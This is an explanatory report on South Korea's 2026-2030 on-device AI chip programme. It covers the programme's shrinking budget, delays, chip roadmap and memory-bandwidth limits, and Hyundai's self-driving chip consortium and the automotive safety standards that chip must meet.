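# South Korea's on-device AI chip project, 2026 to 2030

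## What the project is and what an on-device AI chip does

The K-On-Device AI Semiconductor Technology Development Project is a South Korean programme, running from 2026 to 2030, to develop AI chips that work inside cars, home appliances, robots and drones instead of in a data centre. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (the industry ministry) announced on 11 February 2026 that the project would begin the next month. The government and private companies would together invest 1 trillion won, about $688 million, over five years and aim for some ten chips, according to Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to launch $687 million project to develop on-device AI semiconductors* (2026). The budget later fell to about 800 billion won, and the start slipped to the summer. By November, the target had changed from ten chips to eight chips and two reusable circuit designs, according to 장 (2026), *K-온디바이스,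 2030년까지 자율주행 AI칩 등 10종 개발*.

The plan predates the February announcement. A previous minister, Ahn Deok-geun, presented a project of the same name and size in May 2025, after the ministry spent six months reviewing 193 technology requests. Hyundai Motor, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics, the farm machinery maker Daedong and Korea Aerospace Industries had already joined as future users of the chips, according to Metro Seoul's *Leading the Era of Physical AI*. The ministry later scheduled prototypes for 2028 and ten finished chips by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *700 Billion Won to Be Invested in Manufacturing AI Transformation Next Year* (2025).

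In February, Minister Kim Jung-kwan announced a new start date for the project and a larger package of measures around it. He spoke at FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of data centre AI chips, and the audience included five other chip firms: Telechips, Rebellions, DeepX, Mobilint and HyperAccel. According to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Junggwan* (2026), the package includes a 2 trillion won special budget account for semiconductors, an investment fund for chip design firms and a feasibility review of a shared chip factory that would cost 4.5 trillion won.

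The project belongs to the M.AX (manufacturing AI transformation) Alliance, a government-led group of manufacturers, AI firms and chip firms launched in September 2025. The alliance grew from about 1,000 members to more than 1,300 by late March 2026, according to DigitalToday's *MOTIE says M.AX Alliance expands to 1,300 participants*. The ministry also aims for mass production of two products that could use the chips, humanoid robots from 2029 and AI-driven cars from 2030. If the humanoid chip isn't ready until 2030, robots that enter mass production in 2029 will probably use chips from outside the project. The plan in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Hyundai Motor, and LG Join Forces... M.AX Alliance Officially Launched* left even less time, with mass-production systems for humanoids from 2028, the year of the first chip prototypes.

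### Why a product would do its own computing

박 (2026), in *정부, 국산 AI반도체 개발 속도…삼성 2나노 공정 지원*, defines on-device AI as processing data in the device itself without sending it to an outside server. When someone uses a chatbot, by contrast, their phone sends the question to a data centre, where large chips compute the answer, and the network carries it back. A half-second delay does no harm in a chatbot conversation.

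A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second, so it travels about 2.8 metres during a 100-millisecond round trip to a server. In *지각 특화 AI 반도체 투자 타당성 검토*, a study from the Korean research institute ETRI, 이, 박 and 이 (2025) describe a self-driving car's failure to judge and respond within 0.1 seconds as a direct safety problem. A 100-millisecond round trip would take up all of that time and leave none for computing. That delay is only an example, and a nearby server on a good connection can respond faster (at 30 milliseconds the car travels 0.8 metres). But the worst delays matter more than the average, because the car travels about 56 metres if the connection drops for two seconds.

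The quantity of data is another reason to process it in the car. 이 and colleagues estimate that a car of the kind Waymo operates generates about 10 gigabytes or more of sensor data per second. That is 80 gigabits per second, far more than a car can upload over a mobile network. A server-based system would have to compress or discard most of the data first, and the car would need a capable chip to decide what to discard.

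Two other strengths of on-device chips listed by Metro Seoul, security and low dependence on networks, apply more widely. A home appliance with a camera in the living room doesn't need to send its pictures anywhere if it can interpret them itself, though the chip doesn't stop a manufacturer from sending them anyway. One of the planned chips is for military drones that make decisions and carry out strikes without communications, so they can't use a remote server.

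A company that sells a refrigerator once but runs its AI features on servers has to pay for the computing for as long as the refrigerator is in use. A chip inside the product replaces that recurring cost with a one-time manufacturing cost, but the company has to choose hardware that will still be adequate years later, while AI models keep changing.

The importance of each reason depends on the product. A one-second delay is acceptable in a washing machine, so the case for local computing there rests mostly on privacy and cost. In a car or a drone the case is overwhelming, but it gives little reason to prefer one supplier's chip over another. Hyundai would use a chip in the car for steering either way, so its choice is between a Korean chip and a foreign one.

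### What is inside the chip

A current AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers beforehand by training the model on large computers. The chip in the product only has to apply them, a step called inference. It takes an input such as a camera frame, multiplies the input values by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of the network, which repeats the process. The last layer produces a result, such as that there is a pedestrian on the left.

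Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, which an NPU (neural processing unit) is built to do. It has many small multiply-and-add circuits working at the same time, with a little very fast memory close by. A graphics processor, the usual AI chip in data centres, can do the same arithmetic and much else. According to Samil PwC's *K-팹리스 일병 구하기* (2025), an NPU is less versatile but does more work per watt.

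An NPU cannot run a product by itself, because something also has to read the sensors, run the operating system and send commands to the motors. A system on chip, or SoC, puts general-purpose processors, the NPU, memory control and outside connections on one piece of silicon. To be usable, the SoC also needs a module to hold it and software to drive it, so the project pays for those too.

Power is the first hard limit. A data centre can supply a chip with hundreds of watts and remove the heat. A drone has to fly and compute on the same battery, as 이 and colleagues point out, and a sealed appliance has little room for cooling. Memory is the second limit, and it is clearest in language models.

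Take a language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, the model occupies 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes. That is too much for the fast memory on the chip itself, so the parameters sit in separate memory chips next to it. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for every token the NPU has to read in essentially all the parameters again. If the memory delivers 68 gigabytes per second, it can supply the whole model about 45 times per second:

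68 GB/s ÷ 1.5 GB per token ≈ 45 tokens per second

A faster NPU does not raise this ceiling, but faster memory, a smaller model or fewer bits per parameter would. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 6 billion operations, so 45 tokens per second need about 270 billion operations per second. An NPU capable of 10 trillion operations per second would be idle about 97 percent of the time. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 3 gigabytes and the ceiling would drop to about 23 tokens per second. Software methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them in a single pass can exceed the ceiling. However, the model also has to reread stored data about the conversation so far, which uses some of the bandwidth and slows generation.

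Samil PwC gives power and memory figures for several Korean chips. The last column below shows the result of the same division for these chips when the 3-billion-parameter model answers one user.

| Chip and designer | Intended place | Power | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL-Quad, Rebellions | Data centre | up to about 350 W | 4,800 GB/s | 3,200 |
| Renegade, FuriosaAI | Data centre | 150 W | 1,500 GB/s | 1,000 |
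| ATOM, Rebellions | Data centre | 60–130 W | 256 GB/s | about 170 |
| ARIES, Mobilint | Devices and small computers | 25 W | 66 GB/s | 44 |

The two fastest use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and cost far more than ordinary memory. Memory capacity can be as limiting as speed. DeepX's DX-M1, a 5-watt chip for robots and security systems, comes with 2 gigabytes of memory, and the model in the example would fill three quarters of it.

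Image recognition is limited more by the speed of arithmetic, because the networks are usually smaller and the chip uses each parameter many times on a single picture. A car chip that interprets a dozen sensors therefore needs a different design from a speaker chip that holds a conversation, even if both contain an NPU. 이 and colleagues expect the volume of sensor data to overwhelm the main SoC in robots and cars, and propose a separate chip that processes the data before it reaches the SoC.

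### Who does what

Memory makers such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix design and manufacture their own chips. Most other chips pass through a series of specialised firms.

The air conditioner's manufacturer is the demand company, which decides what the chip has to do, how much power it may use and what it may cost. A fabless company, which has no fabrication plant, designs the chip. For standard parts, such as the general-purpose processor or the connection to memory, it licenses ready-made circuit designs, called semiconductor IP, from firms like the British company Arm. This saves time, but 박 reports that Korean fabless companies have long complained about the fees.

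At this stage the design is still a description of logic. A design house turns it into a physical layout that positions every transistor and wire according to the rules of one foundry's process. The foundry then makes a prototype run to test whether the chip works, and later manufactures it in volume. Since a layout fits only one process, moving to another foundry means redoing much of this work.

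According to 장, demand companies lead the project's development consortia, share their specifications at the start and supply real products and sites for testing, a role the ministry calls "innovative buyer". Demand companies usually get involved only at the end, when they decide whether to buy the chip.

### South Korea's starting position

South Korean companies had 63 percent of the world memory chip market in 2024 but only about 3 percent of the market for all other chips, according to Samil PwC. Their share of world fabless sales was lower still, somewhere above 1 percent. American firms had 70 percent of those sales, Taiwanese firms 14 percent and Chinese firms 12 percent.

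The 1 percent figure is uncertain because Samil PwC attributes its market shares only to unnamed "industry data". Estimates of the Korean share are slightly higher, but still small, for the wider category of system chips, which also includes the non-memory chips that Samsung designs for itself. 이 and colleagues put it at around 3 percent, while the chairman of the Korea Fabless Industry Association said about 2 percent in Financial News' *The Fabless Industry Faces Cold Winds* (2026). The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor* calls the country a global leader in memory but less developed in fabless design and AI chips.

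The companies are tiny. In 2024, Mobilint had sales of 510 million won and HyperAccel 240 million won, each less than half a million dollars. Non-memory chips made up 76 percent of the world semiconductor market that year, but South Korea's great strength is in memory. In its national chip strategy of December 2025, the government identified the fabless sector as a weakness and proposed joint projects with companies that would use the chips to strengthen it, according to Financial News' *Leap to Become World's No. 2 in Semiconductors* (2025).

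The ministry has two reasons for starting with on-device chips, according to 장 (2026), *'K-온디바이스' 키울 국책사업 다음달 착수…예산 8000억원 규모*. First, Nvidia dominates the market for data centre AI chips, but no supplier dominates the market for on-device chips. Second, an on-device chip has to fit the product around it, which favours a country that has both chip designers and world-class manufacturers of cars, appliances and machines. Ahn had made the first point in 2025, describing Intel as the ruler of the PC era, Apple of mobile and Nvidia of generative AI, and the market for AI in physical machines as still "waiting for a new leader".

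The ministry's claim that nobody dominates the market is open to dispute. 이 and colleagues, who work at a Korean research institute that favours state investment in AI chips, say a few firms already control the on-device AI market through proprietary hardware standards and patents. They see an opening for their proposed chip, which would sit between the sensors and the main processor, and advise Korean firms to complement the established suppliers instead of trying to replace them. Nvidia is also well ahead in some of the project's target markets. According to Samil PwC, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics use its Jetson Thor chip in robots, and Mercedes-Benz has adopted its car platform. The ministry's description probably fits household appliances better than cars or humanoids.

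The second part of the argument is stronger, since Hyundai and LG make products in very large numbers. But having manufacturers nearby doesn't guarantee that they will buy the chip, and Samil PwC notes that companies have good reason to prefer a proven chip to a new one.

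## How the budget fell to 800 billion won and the start slipped

On 20 May 2025 the industry ministry signed memorandums of understanding with Korean chip designers and the five manufacturers, including Hyundai Motor, that were to use the chips. According to Metro Seoul, the ministry had sorted the 193 technology requests into four fields (cars, home appliances, machinery and robots, and defence) and picked six development projects. It wanted government funding to begin in 2026, but the money still had to come through the state budget.

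A second agreement followed on 30 September 2025, at a forum in Seongnam, near Seoul. This one also included foundries and suppliers of semiconductor IP, which were to help the project's companies get prototypes on time and at a reasonable price. Minister Kim Jung-kwan promised a quick start in 2026, as 장 (2025) reported in *산업부, K-온디바이스 AI반도체 생태계 구축 위한 포럼 개최*.

### The skipped feasibility study

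To keep to that date, the ministry had applied for an exemption from the preliminary feasibility study, which South Korea usually uses to check whether a large state-funded project is worth its cost before the government commits to it. These studies can lead to deep budget cuts. The budget for K-Cloud, a programme for Korean data centre chips, fell from a planned 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion after its study, according to Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy*.

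The on-device project was one of 20 new projects in the 2026 budget that got the exemption, 14 of them related to AI, according to Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?*. When the National Assembly passed that budget in December 2025, the project's planned cost was 997.3 billion won, which officials and newspapers rounded to 1 trillion.

Bizhankook complained that most of the exempt AI projects had no detailed business plan or survey of demand. That seems too harsh for the chip project, since the ministry had reviewed the requests and had manufacturers' support before it asked for money. But companies that ask for subsidised chips have little reason to question the price. In a feasibility study, people with no stake in the project would have assessed whether ten chips were worth 1 trillion won.

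### Waiting for the call

The next step was a call for proposals, a public notice inviting companies to apply for the money. *K-온디바이스 AI 과제, 최종 컨소시엄 확정* (전, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to publish it in January 2026 and then moved it to March. In February the minister was still promising a March start, but the ministry published no call in March, April or May.

전, a reporter at the technology news site ZDNet Korea, blames a budget conflict between ministries but doesn't name them or describe the disagreement. They may have argued about the project's size, who would control it, or its overlap with another programme. Bizhankook had warned in December that ministries were competing for AI programmes, and the Ministry of Science and ICT had two exempt programmes, at 1 trillion won each. One was for physical AI software, which controls machines such as robots and cars. The science ministry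 could plausibly have been involved in a dispute over overlap, but this is a guess.

In late May the head of the government's Budget Office, Cho Yong-beom, visited FuriosaAI and met the heads of five AI chip companies, including Mobilint and HyperAccel, which later won parts of the project. A science ministry official also attended. They discussed the following year's spending, according to Digital Today's *Korea government meets NPU startups to hear on fiscal investment direction*, so the meeting probably did little for a project that already had money for 2026 and couldn't yet spend it. On 27 May a ZDNet Korea headline called the project adrift and likened it to a shop that is open but has no business.

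The chip designers bore part of the cost of the delay. An industry source told 전 that companies had kept staff and development capacity free without knowing when the work would begin. 전 gives no figure for this cost. As a rough example, a fabless company that held 20 engineers ready for eight months, at 100 million won each per year, would spend about 1.3 billion won, more than twice Mobilint's entire sales in 2024. The real loss was probably smaller, because the engineers could do other work in the meantime. But several companies competed for the robot and appliance work, and any that kept engineers free and then lost got nothing for the wait.

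### The final budget and who pays it

On 2 June 2026 the ministry announced a final budget of 800.23 billion won for 2026 to 2030, 장 reported. About 511.1 billion of it comes from the state, and companies provide the rest:

800.23 − 511.1 ≈ 289.1 billion won from companies

289.1 ÷ 800.23 ≈ 36 percent

The total was 197 billion won, or about a fifth, below the December plan. 장 doesn't give the state and company shares of the earlier plan, so it isn't clear whose contribution shrank.

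Accounts also differ on which companies pay the 289 billion won. TechNews' *韓國拍板 8 千億韓圜車載 AI 晶片計畫，預算縮水業界憂商用前景* (2026) reports that all the participating companies contribute, whereas 전 writes that the demand companies cover it. The difference is important for the start-ups, because a designer with almost no sales would have to raise its share from investors. It matters less for the project as a whole, because larger companies are almost certainly paying most of the money either way. The companies' share averages 58 billion won a year, more than 75 times the combined 2024 sales of Mobilint and HyperAccel.

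It is still unclear who cut the budget and why. 장 reports the cut without giving a reason, and 전 mentions the dispute between ministries only as the cause of the delay. The dispute may have caused the cut too, or a routine review may have lowered the total. South Korea's National Finance Act provides for a separate review of the plans and costs of projects that skip the feasibility study, though neither reporter mentions one.

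A general shortage of AI funding is a less likely explanation. The National Assembly had cut the government's AI request for 2026 by only 2 percent, according to Bizhankook, and the remaining 9.93 trillion won was about three times the 2025 figure.

The number of planned items stayed at ten, so the average budget per item fell from about 100 billion won to 80 billion, which has to cover modules and software as well as the chip. The ministry isn't dividing the money evenly. The government is putting about 90 billion won into the home appliance part, according to *'스스로 생각하는 냉장고·청소기' 만든다* (김, 2026). That part covers three of the ten items but gets less than a fifth of the state's contribution. When the ministry announced the smaller budget, Kim Jung-kwan also promised help beyond research and development, with testing, mass production, finance and changes to regulation, but 장 gives no sums for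 it.

### Why the published figures differ

Articles give different budgets for the project mostly because of when they were published. Those from before June 2026 give 1 trillion won, and later ones give 800 billion. The 700 billion won in the headline of a 2025 Asia Business Daily article is not the project's budget but the planned spending on AI across manufacturing in 2026 alone.

Some reports also treat the whole budget as public money. *Korea to Invest 800.2 Billion Won in 10 Homegrown AI Chips* (Kim, 2026) attributes all 800.2 billion won to the government, which overstates the state's contribution by about 289 billion won.

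The dollar figures also differ because the won moved a good deal during 2026. In February, Lokmat Times converted 1 trillion won to $687.8 million, a rate of about 1,454 won to the dollar. DIGITIMES Asia's *South Korea finalizes US$520 million on-device AI chip budget amid industry doubts* puts the final budget of 800 billion won at $520 million, Herald Business' *MOU signed at M.AX AI semiconductor assembly* puts it at $526 million, and Kim's article puts it at about $529 million. These figures imply rates between 1,513 and 1,539 won. Comparing the February figure with the lowest of the three gives a cut of 24 percent, but the cut in won was 20 percent.

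By September the won had recovered to about 1,365 to the dollar, judging by the conversion in *Korea sets $15.6 billion budget for chips and AI initiatives in 2027* (Chea, 2026). At that rate, the same 800.23 billion won is worth $586 million.

### How the project compares with other AI spending

On 29 June 2026, four weeks after the ministry fixed the project's budget, President Lee Jae Myung presented a ten-year investment plan of 1,350 trillion won (about $880 billion). Companies would provide nearly all of the money. Samsung and SK hynix would spend 800 trillion won on memory chips, including four new factories, and SK Group, GS Group and the internet company Naver would spend 550 trillion won on AI data centres, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026).

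The memory investment alone is a thousand times the project's budget. The project averages 160 billion won a year, about 0.12 percent of the whole plan's 135 trillion. This ratio is a poor guide to whether the project has enough money, because designing a chip costs far less than building a factory. But most of the new investment is going into memory, where South Korea is already strong.

A fairer comparison is with other public spending. On 1 September the cabinet approved a 2027 budget bill with 21.3 trillion won for AI and the "Three Mega-Projects", the government's name for its plans in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI. The state's contribution to the on-device project averages 102 billion won a year, about 0.5 percent of that sum. However, the 21.3 trillion won covers much more than chips. Chea reports that 1.9 trillion won of it will fund water and power infrastructure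 for the four planned factories.

The bill would provide 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 top-tier Nvidia graphics processors, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). That is more than seven times what the state will put into the on-device project over five years. Another 800 billion won would go to AI training data, as much as the project's entire budget, including company money. The bill also provides 20 billion won to get Korean NPUs working well with AI models and services.

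The bill also includes 3.1 trillion won for physical AI, the category closest to the project. Some of that may be the project's money for 2027, but Financial News doesn't give a detailed enough breakdown to tell. The bill puts the special account for semiconductors at 2.6 trillion won, up from the industry ministry's February figure of 2 trillion. Planned spending on chips therefore rose in the same year that the on-device project lost a fifth of its budget.

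### From the call to the November roadmap

The call for proposals finally came in June. On 15 June the ministry also held an assembly of the chip companies in the M.AX Alliance, where it launched a task force to help designers with semiconductor IP and foundry access, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Chip Design to Production*.

The ministry wanted work to begin in July. 김 says the appliance part lasts 54 months, which matches the time from July 2026 to the end of 2030. But 전 reported that the consortia of manufacturers, chip designers and design houses carrying out the work weren't final until 31 August, which left 52 months. A March start would have left 58, so the delay shortened the development time by about a tenth.

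By the end of August, the project had spent none of its 166.55 billion won of state money for 2026, according to Edaily's *AI 하루 늦으면 한 세대 뒤처진다더니* (2026). This was because the ministry had no final consortia to pay until the last day of that month. Bizhankook had put the 2026 budget at 185 billion won, about 11 percent more, and neither outlet explains the difference.

The 2026 allocation is about a third of the state's planned five-year contribution. At an even pace of spending, the project would use only about 34 billion won between September and December. Unless the ministry pays out much faster than that or carries the rest into 2027, part of the first year's budget will go unused.

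The ministry presented its roadmap on 12 November. The ministry now dates the start of the project to June, the month of the call, though the consortia were not final until the end of August. According to 장 and 박, the roadmap covers eight chips and two semiconductor IP blocks, all due by 2030. The manufacturers' names in the table come from 전's account of the consortia.

| Item | Number | Manufacturer meant to use it |
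|---|---|---|
| Chip for self-driving cars | 1 | Hyundai Motor |
| Chips for smart home appliances | 3 | LG Electronics |
| Chip for collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories | 1 | Doosan Robotics |
| Chip for humanoid robots | 1 | LG Electronics |
| Chip for farm robots | 1 | Daedong |
| Chip for drones | 1 | Korea Aerospace Industries |
| IP block for advanced manufacturing processes | 1 | None named |
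| IP block for extreme environments | 1 | None named |

In September 2025 the target had been ten on-device chips. An IP block is a circuit design that engineers still have to build into a chip before it can go into a product. But several chips can use the same block, so the two blocks could eventually be worth more to the industry than two extra chips. Neither 장 nor 박 explains whether the ministry dropped two chips or always meant to count IP blocks.

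The ministry plans to have one appliance chip manufactured more than a year early and wants the other groups to speed up too. 장 writes that the roadmap contains a detailed schedule for all ten items, but 장 gives no dates for individual chips.

A new strategy committee, co-chaired by a vice industry minister and Kyung Hee University president Kim Jin-sang, will oversee the work. It will approve a development plan at the start of each year, check progress, and step in when technical problems or conflicts between companies hold up a chip. The first plan is due in early 2027, only a few months after the consortia became final.

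## The self-driving car chip for Hyundai

Hyundai Motor leads the consortium for the car chip and is its intended buyer. But Hyundai has already picked Nvidia's computers and software for cars it will sell from 2028, and the Korean chip isn't due until 2030. By then, the Korean chip will have to replace a system that Hyundai's engineers know and its customers already use.

### What the chip has to do

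Atria AI, the driving software Hyundai is developing with its subsidiary 42dot, gives a fair idea of the work involved. The test cars have eight cameras and one forward radar and use no high-definition maps, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Atria AI' with 400 Trillion Calculations per Second Races to Catch Up*. A single neural network does everything from interpreting the images to controlling the car, a method called end-to-end driving. In older systems, one network finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians (perception), and other software predicts their movements and chooses a path and speed (planning).

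With either method the chip has to keep up with the cameras. Many car cameras take 30 images a second, so a new set arrives every 33 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h moves 0.9 metres in that time. Eight cameras at that rate produce 240 images a second. The NPU in the Atria test cars can perform about 400 trillion operations per second, or 400 TOPS in the industry's shorthand, so the most it can spend on each image is:

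400 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 1.7 trillion operations

The real figure is lower, because an NPU spends part of its time waiting for data from memory.

The chip also has to be consistently fast. Suppose it normally processes a set of images in 20 milliseconds but needs 80 milliseconds for one set in a thousand. At 30 sets a second, a slow set would come up about every 33 seconds, and a car moving at 100 km/h would travel an extra 1.7 metres before it could react. Designers therefore reserve processor time and memory access for the driving software, so that playing a film on the back-seat screen can't slow it down.

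The chip also has to last for many years in a car. The usual test standard for car chips, AEC-Q100, grades them by the temperatures they must withstand. Grade 2 runs from −40 to 105 °C and Grade 1 from −40 to 125 °C, while ordinary consumer chips are often limited to about 70 °C. In one test, 231 chips from three production batches run hot for 1,000 hours, and none may fail. The test takes six weeks and may have to be repeated after a significant design change.

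### How the safety levels work

While AEC-Q100 covers how rarely a chip fails, a second standard, ISO 26262, covers the harm a failure could do to people. Engineers list the ways a fault could endanger someone and score each on three scales: how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm (1 to 3). A table in the standard converts the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, in effect by adding them up.

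| Sum of the scores | Level | Limit on dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | No ASIL, normal quality control | None |
| 7 | ASIL A | None |
| 8 | ASIL B | 100 per billion hours (recommended) |
| 9 | ASIL C | 100 per billion hours |
| 10 | ASIL D | 10 per billion hours |

If a driving computer shuts down on a motorway, the injuries could be fatal (3), and the car is often on motorways (4). Nearly every driver who is watching the road and hears a warning can take over (1), so the total is 8, which means ASIL B. If the only person in the car is asleep on the back seat, nobody can take over (3), so the total is 10, which means ASIL D. This simplified case shows why a chip for cars that drive themselves is harder to get approved than one for cars that assist a driver.

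A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year drive 400 million hours in total. Across that fleet, the ASIL D failure limit allows up to four dangerous failures a year, and the ASIL B limit up to 40. The limits apply to the whole function, including sensors and power supply, so the chip can account for only part of the allowed failures.

Meeting the safety requirements takes extra circuits. A common method is to run the same instructions on two copies of a processor and compare the results at every step, which roughly doubles the silicon for that processor. Memory needs extra bits to detect and correct errors, typically 8 for every 64, or 12.5 percent more. Engineers then have to inject faults into the design, usually in simulation, and document that the circuits catch enough of them.

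Few designers build a whole driving chip to ASIL D. Under the standard, two sufficiently independent ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement, so a carmaker can pair a large chip with a small safety controller or a second computer. Samsung's Exynos Auto V920, a dashboard processor that Hyundai selected in 2023, supports ASIL B, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's Exynos Verified by Audi and Volkswagen Also Installed in Hyundai Vehicles*. The consortium hasn't announced a safety level for its chip.

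It hasn't announced a cost for certification either. The industry ministry runs a separate programme to help Korean chip designers with ISO 26262, and driver-assistance chips are eligible. The Korea Automotive Technology Institute provides the testing and advice itself instead of paying companies to buy them, according to its *자동차용 반도체 및 모듈 기능안전 기업지원 수혜기업 모집 공고* (2026).

A better guide to how long development may take is the first car chip from LX Semicon, one of the three companies in Hyundai's consortium. Hyundai and Kia chose LX Semicon as supplier in April 2023, and the chip, the LX61101, entered mass production in August 2026 after about three years of development and quality checks (권, 2026, *LX세미콘, 현대차·기아에 첫 국산 MCU 공급…3년 개발 끝 양산*). The LX61101 is a microcontroller, a small chip that runs one piece of equipment. It controls motors, such as the one that lowers a car window again when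 something is caught in it, and its processor runs at 40 megahertz. A chip that drives the car needs several far faster processors, an NPU and much more memory, and the consortium has four years and four months to develop it.

### Hyundai's search for a designer

전 reports that for some time Hyundai found no suitable fabless partner to design the chip, and that it moved towards having its own organisation do the work. Hyundai once had the beginnings of such an organisation in its Semiconductor Strategy Office, which it set up in early 2022. It closed the office in late 2024 and divided the work between its vehicle platform division and its purchasing departments, according to TrendForce's *Hyundai Disbands Semiconductor Strategy Office, Setback to In-house Autonomous Chip Ambition* (2024).

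In the end Hyundai chose three companies. HyperAccel, a start-up that is also working on an appliance chip, designs the NPU. LX Semicon designs the SoC around it. Gaonchips, the design house, takes part in the whole process because it has the most experience with car chips of the three.

Size seems to have counted for a lot. *LX세미콘, 현대차 공급망 합류…제네시스향 차세대 ADAS칩 개발 협력* (전, 2026) cites an industry source who said that Hyundai preferred a fabless company of some scale and that LX Semicon would also manage mass production. This preference makes sense because a carmaker needs the same part for as long as it builds and repairs a model, often more than ten years, and HyperAccel had almost no sales in 2024.

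LX Semicon is South Korea's largest fabless chip company. It belongs to the LX group, which split from LG in 2021, and mainly makes display driver chips, which control the pixels of a screen, according to The Investor. It is large enough to handle production, but it has only one car chip in mass production so far, the LX61101. When the deal was first reported in June, sources named heat-dissipating substrates and microcontrollers as the areas of cooperation, and LX Semicon wouldn't confirm any of it. By the end of August, its role had expanded considerably, to responsibility for the whole SoC.

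Kim Joo-young, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, founded HyperAccel in 2023 to build chips that run large language models in data centres. The company designed its processor to use as much of the available memory bandwidth as possible, but image recognition depends more on the speed of arithmetic, so it can't simply shrink the design for use in a car.

The designer's experience with language models could still make it a good choice if Hyundai moves to vision-language-action models by 2030. These models combine camera images with reasoning in language before they choose an action. A model that writes out its reasoning token by token has the same memory problem as a chatbot. 42dot is also developing vision-language-action models and planned to start testing them in real cars in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving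 by 2029*.

Splitting the work among three companies also has drawbacks. If HyperAccel changes how its NPU reads memory, LX Semicon may have to change the SoC, and Gaonchips may have to change the layout. ISO 26262 requires companies that share development to agree on who does which part of the safety work, but a gap between two companies' parts can go unnoticed until the first prototype.

### Self-driving or driver assistance?

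The ministry's roadmap lists an AI chip for self-driving cars. An industry source described it to 전 more modestly, as a driver-assistance chip that was already behind schedule before the on-device project began. The source said Samsung will manufacture it on its 5-nanometre process. According to 전's June article, Hyundai wants the chip for Genesis, its premium brand.

On the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, Levels 2 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the driving. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a defined area and needs no driver there. Carmakers have added unofficial levels between these two. In Hyundai's plan, drivers can take their hands off the wheel on highways at Level 2+ and on city streets at Level 2++, but they are still responsible for the driving.

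So the two descriptions may refer to much the same chip. A Level 2++ chip has to interpret a busy junction, as a Level 4 chip does, and Hyundai's 2029 goal for Atria is only Level 2++. Level 4 mostly adds the ability to carry on safely after a fault, because no driver is there to take over. A second chip can provide some of that ability. Still, "self-driving" implies more than anyone outside the ministry has described, and the source's account is more specific about the car, the process and the history.

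An October 2025 article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki supports the source's account of the history. It reported that Hyundai had ordered an 8-nanometre self-driving chip, which Hyundai had designed in-house and Samsung would manufacture. It also reported that a 5-nanometre self-driving chip order, which the industry had expected, had slipped to 2026. The 5-nanometre chip is very probably the one now in the project.

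The state subsidy mainly lowers Hyundai's costs if the company would have ordered the chip anyway, but it gives HyperAccel and LX Semicon new work if Hyundai would otherwise have designed the chip alone or dropped it. Hyundai's long search makes the second case plausible, though Hyundai is the participant that least needs help paying for a chip.

### Budget and schedule

Neither 장 nor 전 gives a budget or a performance target for the car chip alone. Excluding about 90 billion won for the appliance chips, about 421 billion won of state funding remains for the other seven items, an average of roughly 60 billion each. The car chip probably gets more than that, since it needs an advanced process and safety certification that a farm robot's chip may not need.

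Sources also differ on what was planned for 2030. In June 전 wrote that Hyundai aimed to finish development that year. In August the industry source said that 2030 had been the target for mass production and that the work could now move quickly. The roadmap's target is only a chip that the consortium has developed and tested by 2030. Samsung plans three 5-nanometre prototype runs in 2027, according to 박, but nobody has said whether one of them will include the car chip.

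Hyundai expected to finish developing the 8-nanometre chip described in the SemiWiki post by 2028 and start mass production in 2030. If the consortium finishes its chip in 2030 and the gap is also two years, mass production would start in 2032.

Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, describes a similar pace. It leads a forum that has matched Korean chip firms with carmakers since September 2025. In its first year, the forum found 19 possible joint projects, settled on 13 chips and agreed on target models with Hyundai and Kia for nine of them. Company president Lee Gyu-suk said the first will appear in production cars in 2029 at the earliest and that developing a car chip takes two to three years (함, 2026, *이규석 현대모비스 사장, “국산 車반도체 2029년 첫 탑재…자생 생태계 키운다”*). The driving chip can therefore enter mass production in 2030 only if the first or second prototype works.

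### The chips it would have to displace

Designers publish peak speeds for most chips competing in this market. The table compares some from 2025 and 2026 with the NPU in the Atria test cars.

| Chip | Designer | Peak AI speed |
|---|---|---|
| TDA5 family | Texas Instruments, US | 10 to 1,200 TOPS |
| DRIVE AGX Thor | Nvidia, US | 1,000 TOPS |
| Turing | XPeng, China | up to 750 TOPS |
| Journey 6P | Horizon Robotics, China | 560 TOPS |
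| NPU in the Atria test cars | Not named | about 400 TOPS |

These figures are only a rough guide. Nvidia's 1,000 TOPS is Thor's speed on 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia also advertises 2,000 TOPS, the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. Other designers don't always state which number size their figures apply to. Nvidia's full reference design, DRIVE Hyperion 10, has two Thor chips and reads 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). It has five times the computing speed of the Atria test cars, and Nvidia intends it to reach Level 4.

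The consortium's choice of a 5-nanometre process doesn't rule out a competitive chip. Texas Instruments also designed its TDA5 family for an automotive 5-nanometre process. But Thor and Turing were already in production cars in 2025. A Korean chip that matched Thor in 2030 would be five years behind it, and the designers of Thor and Turing will have newer chips by then.

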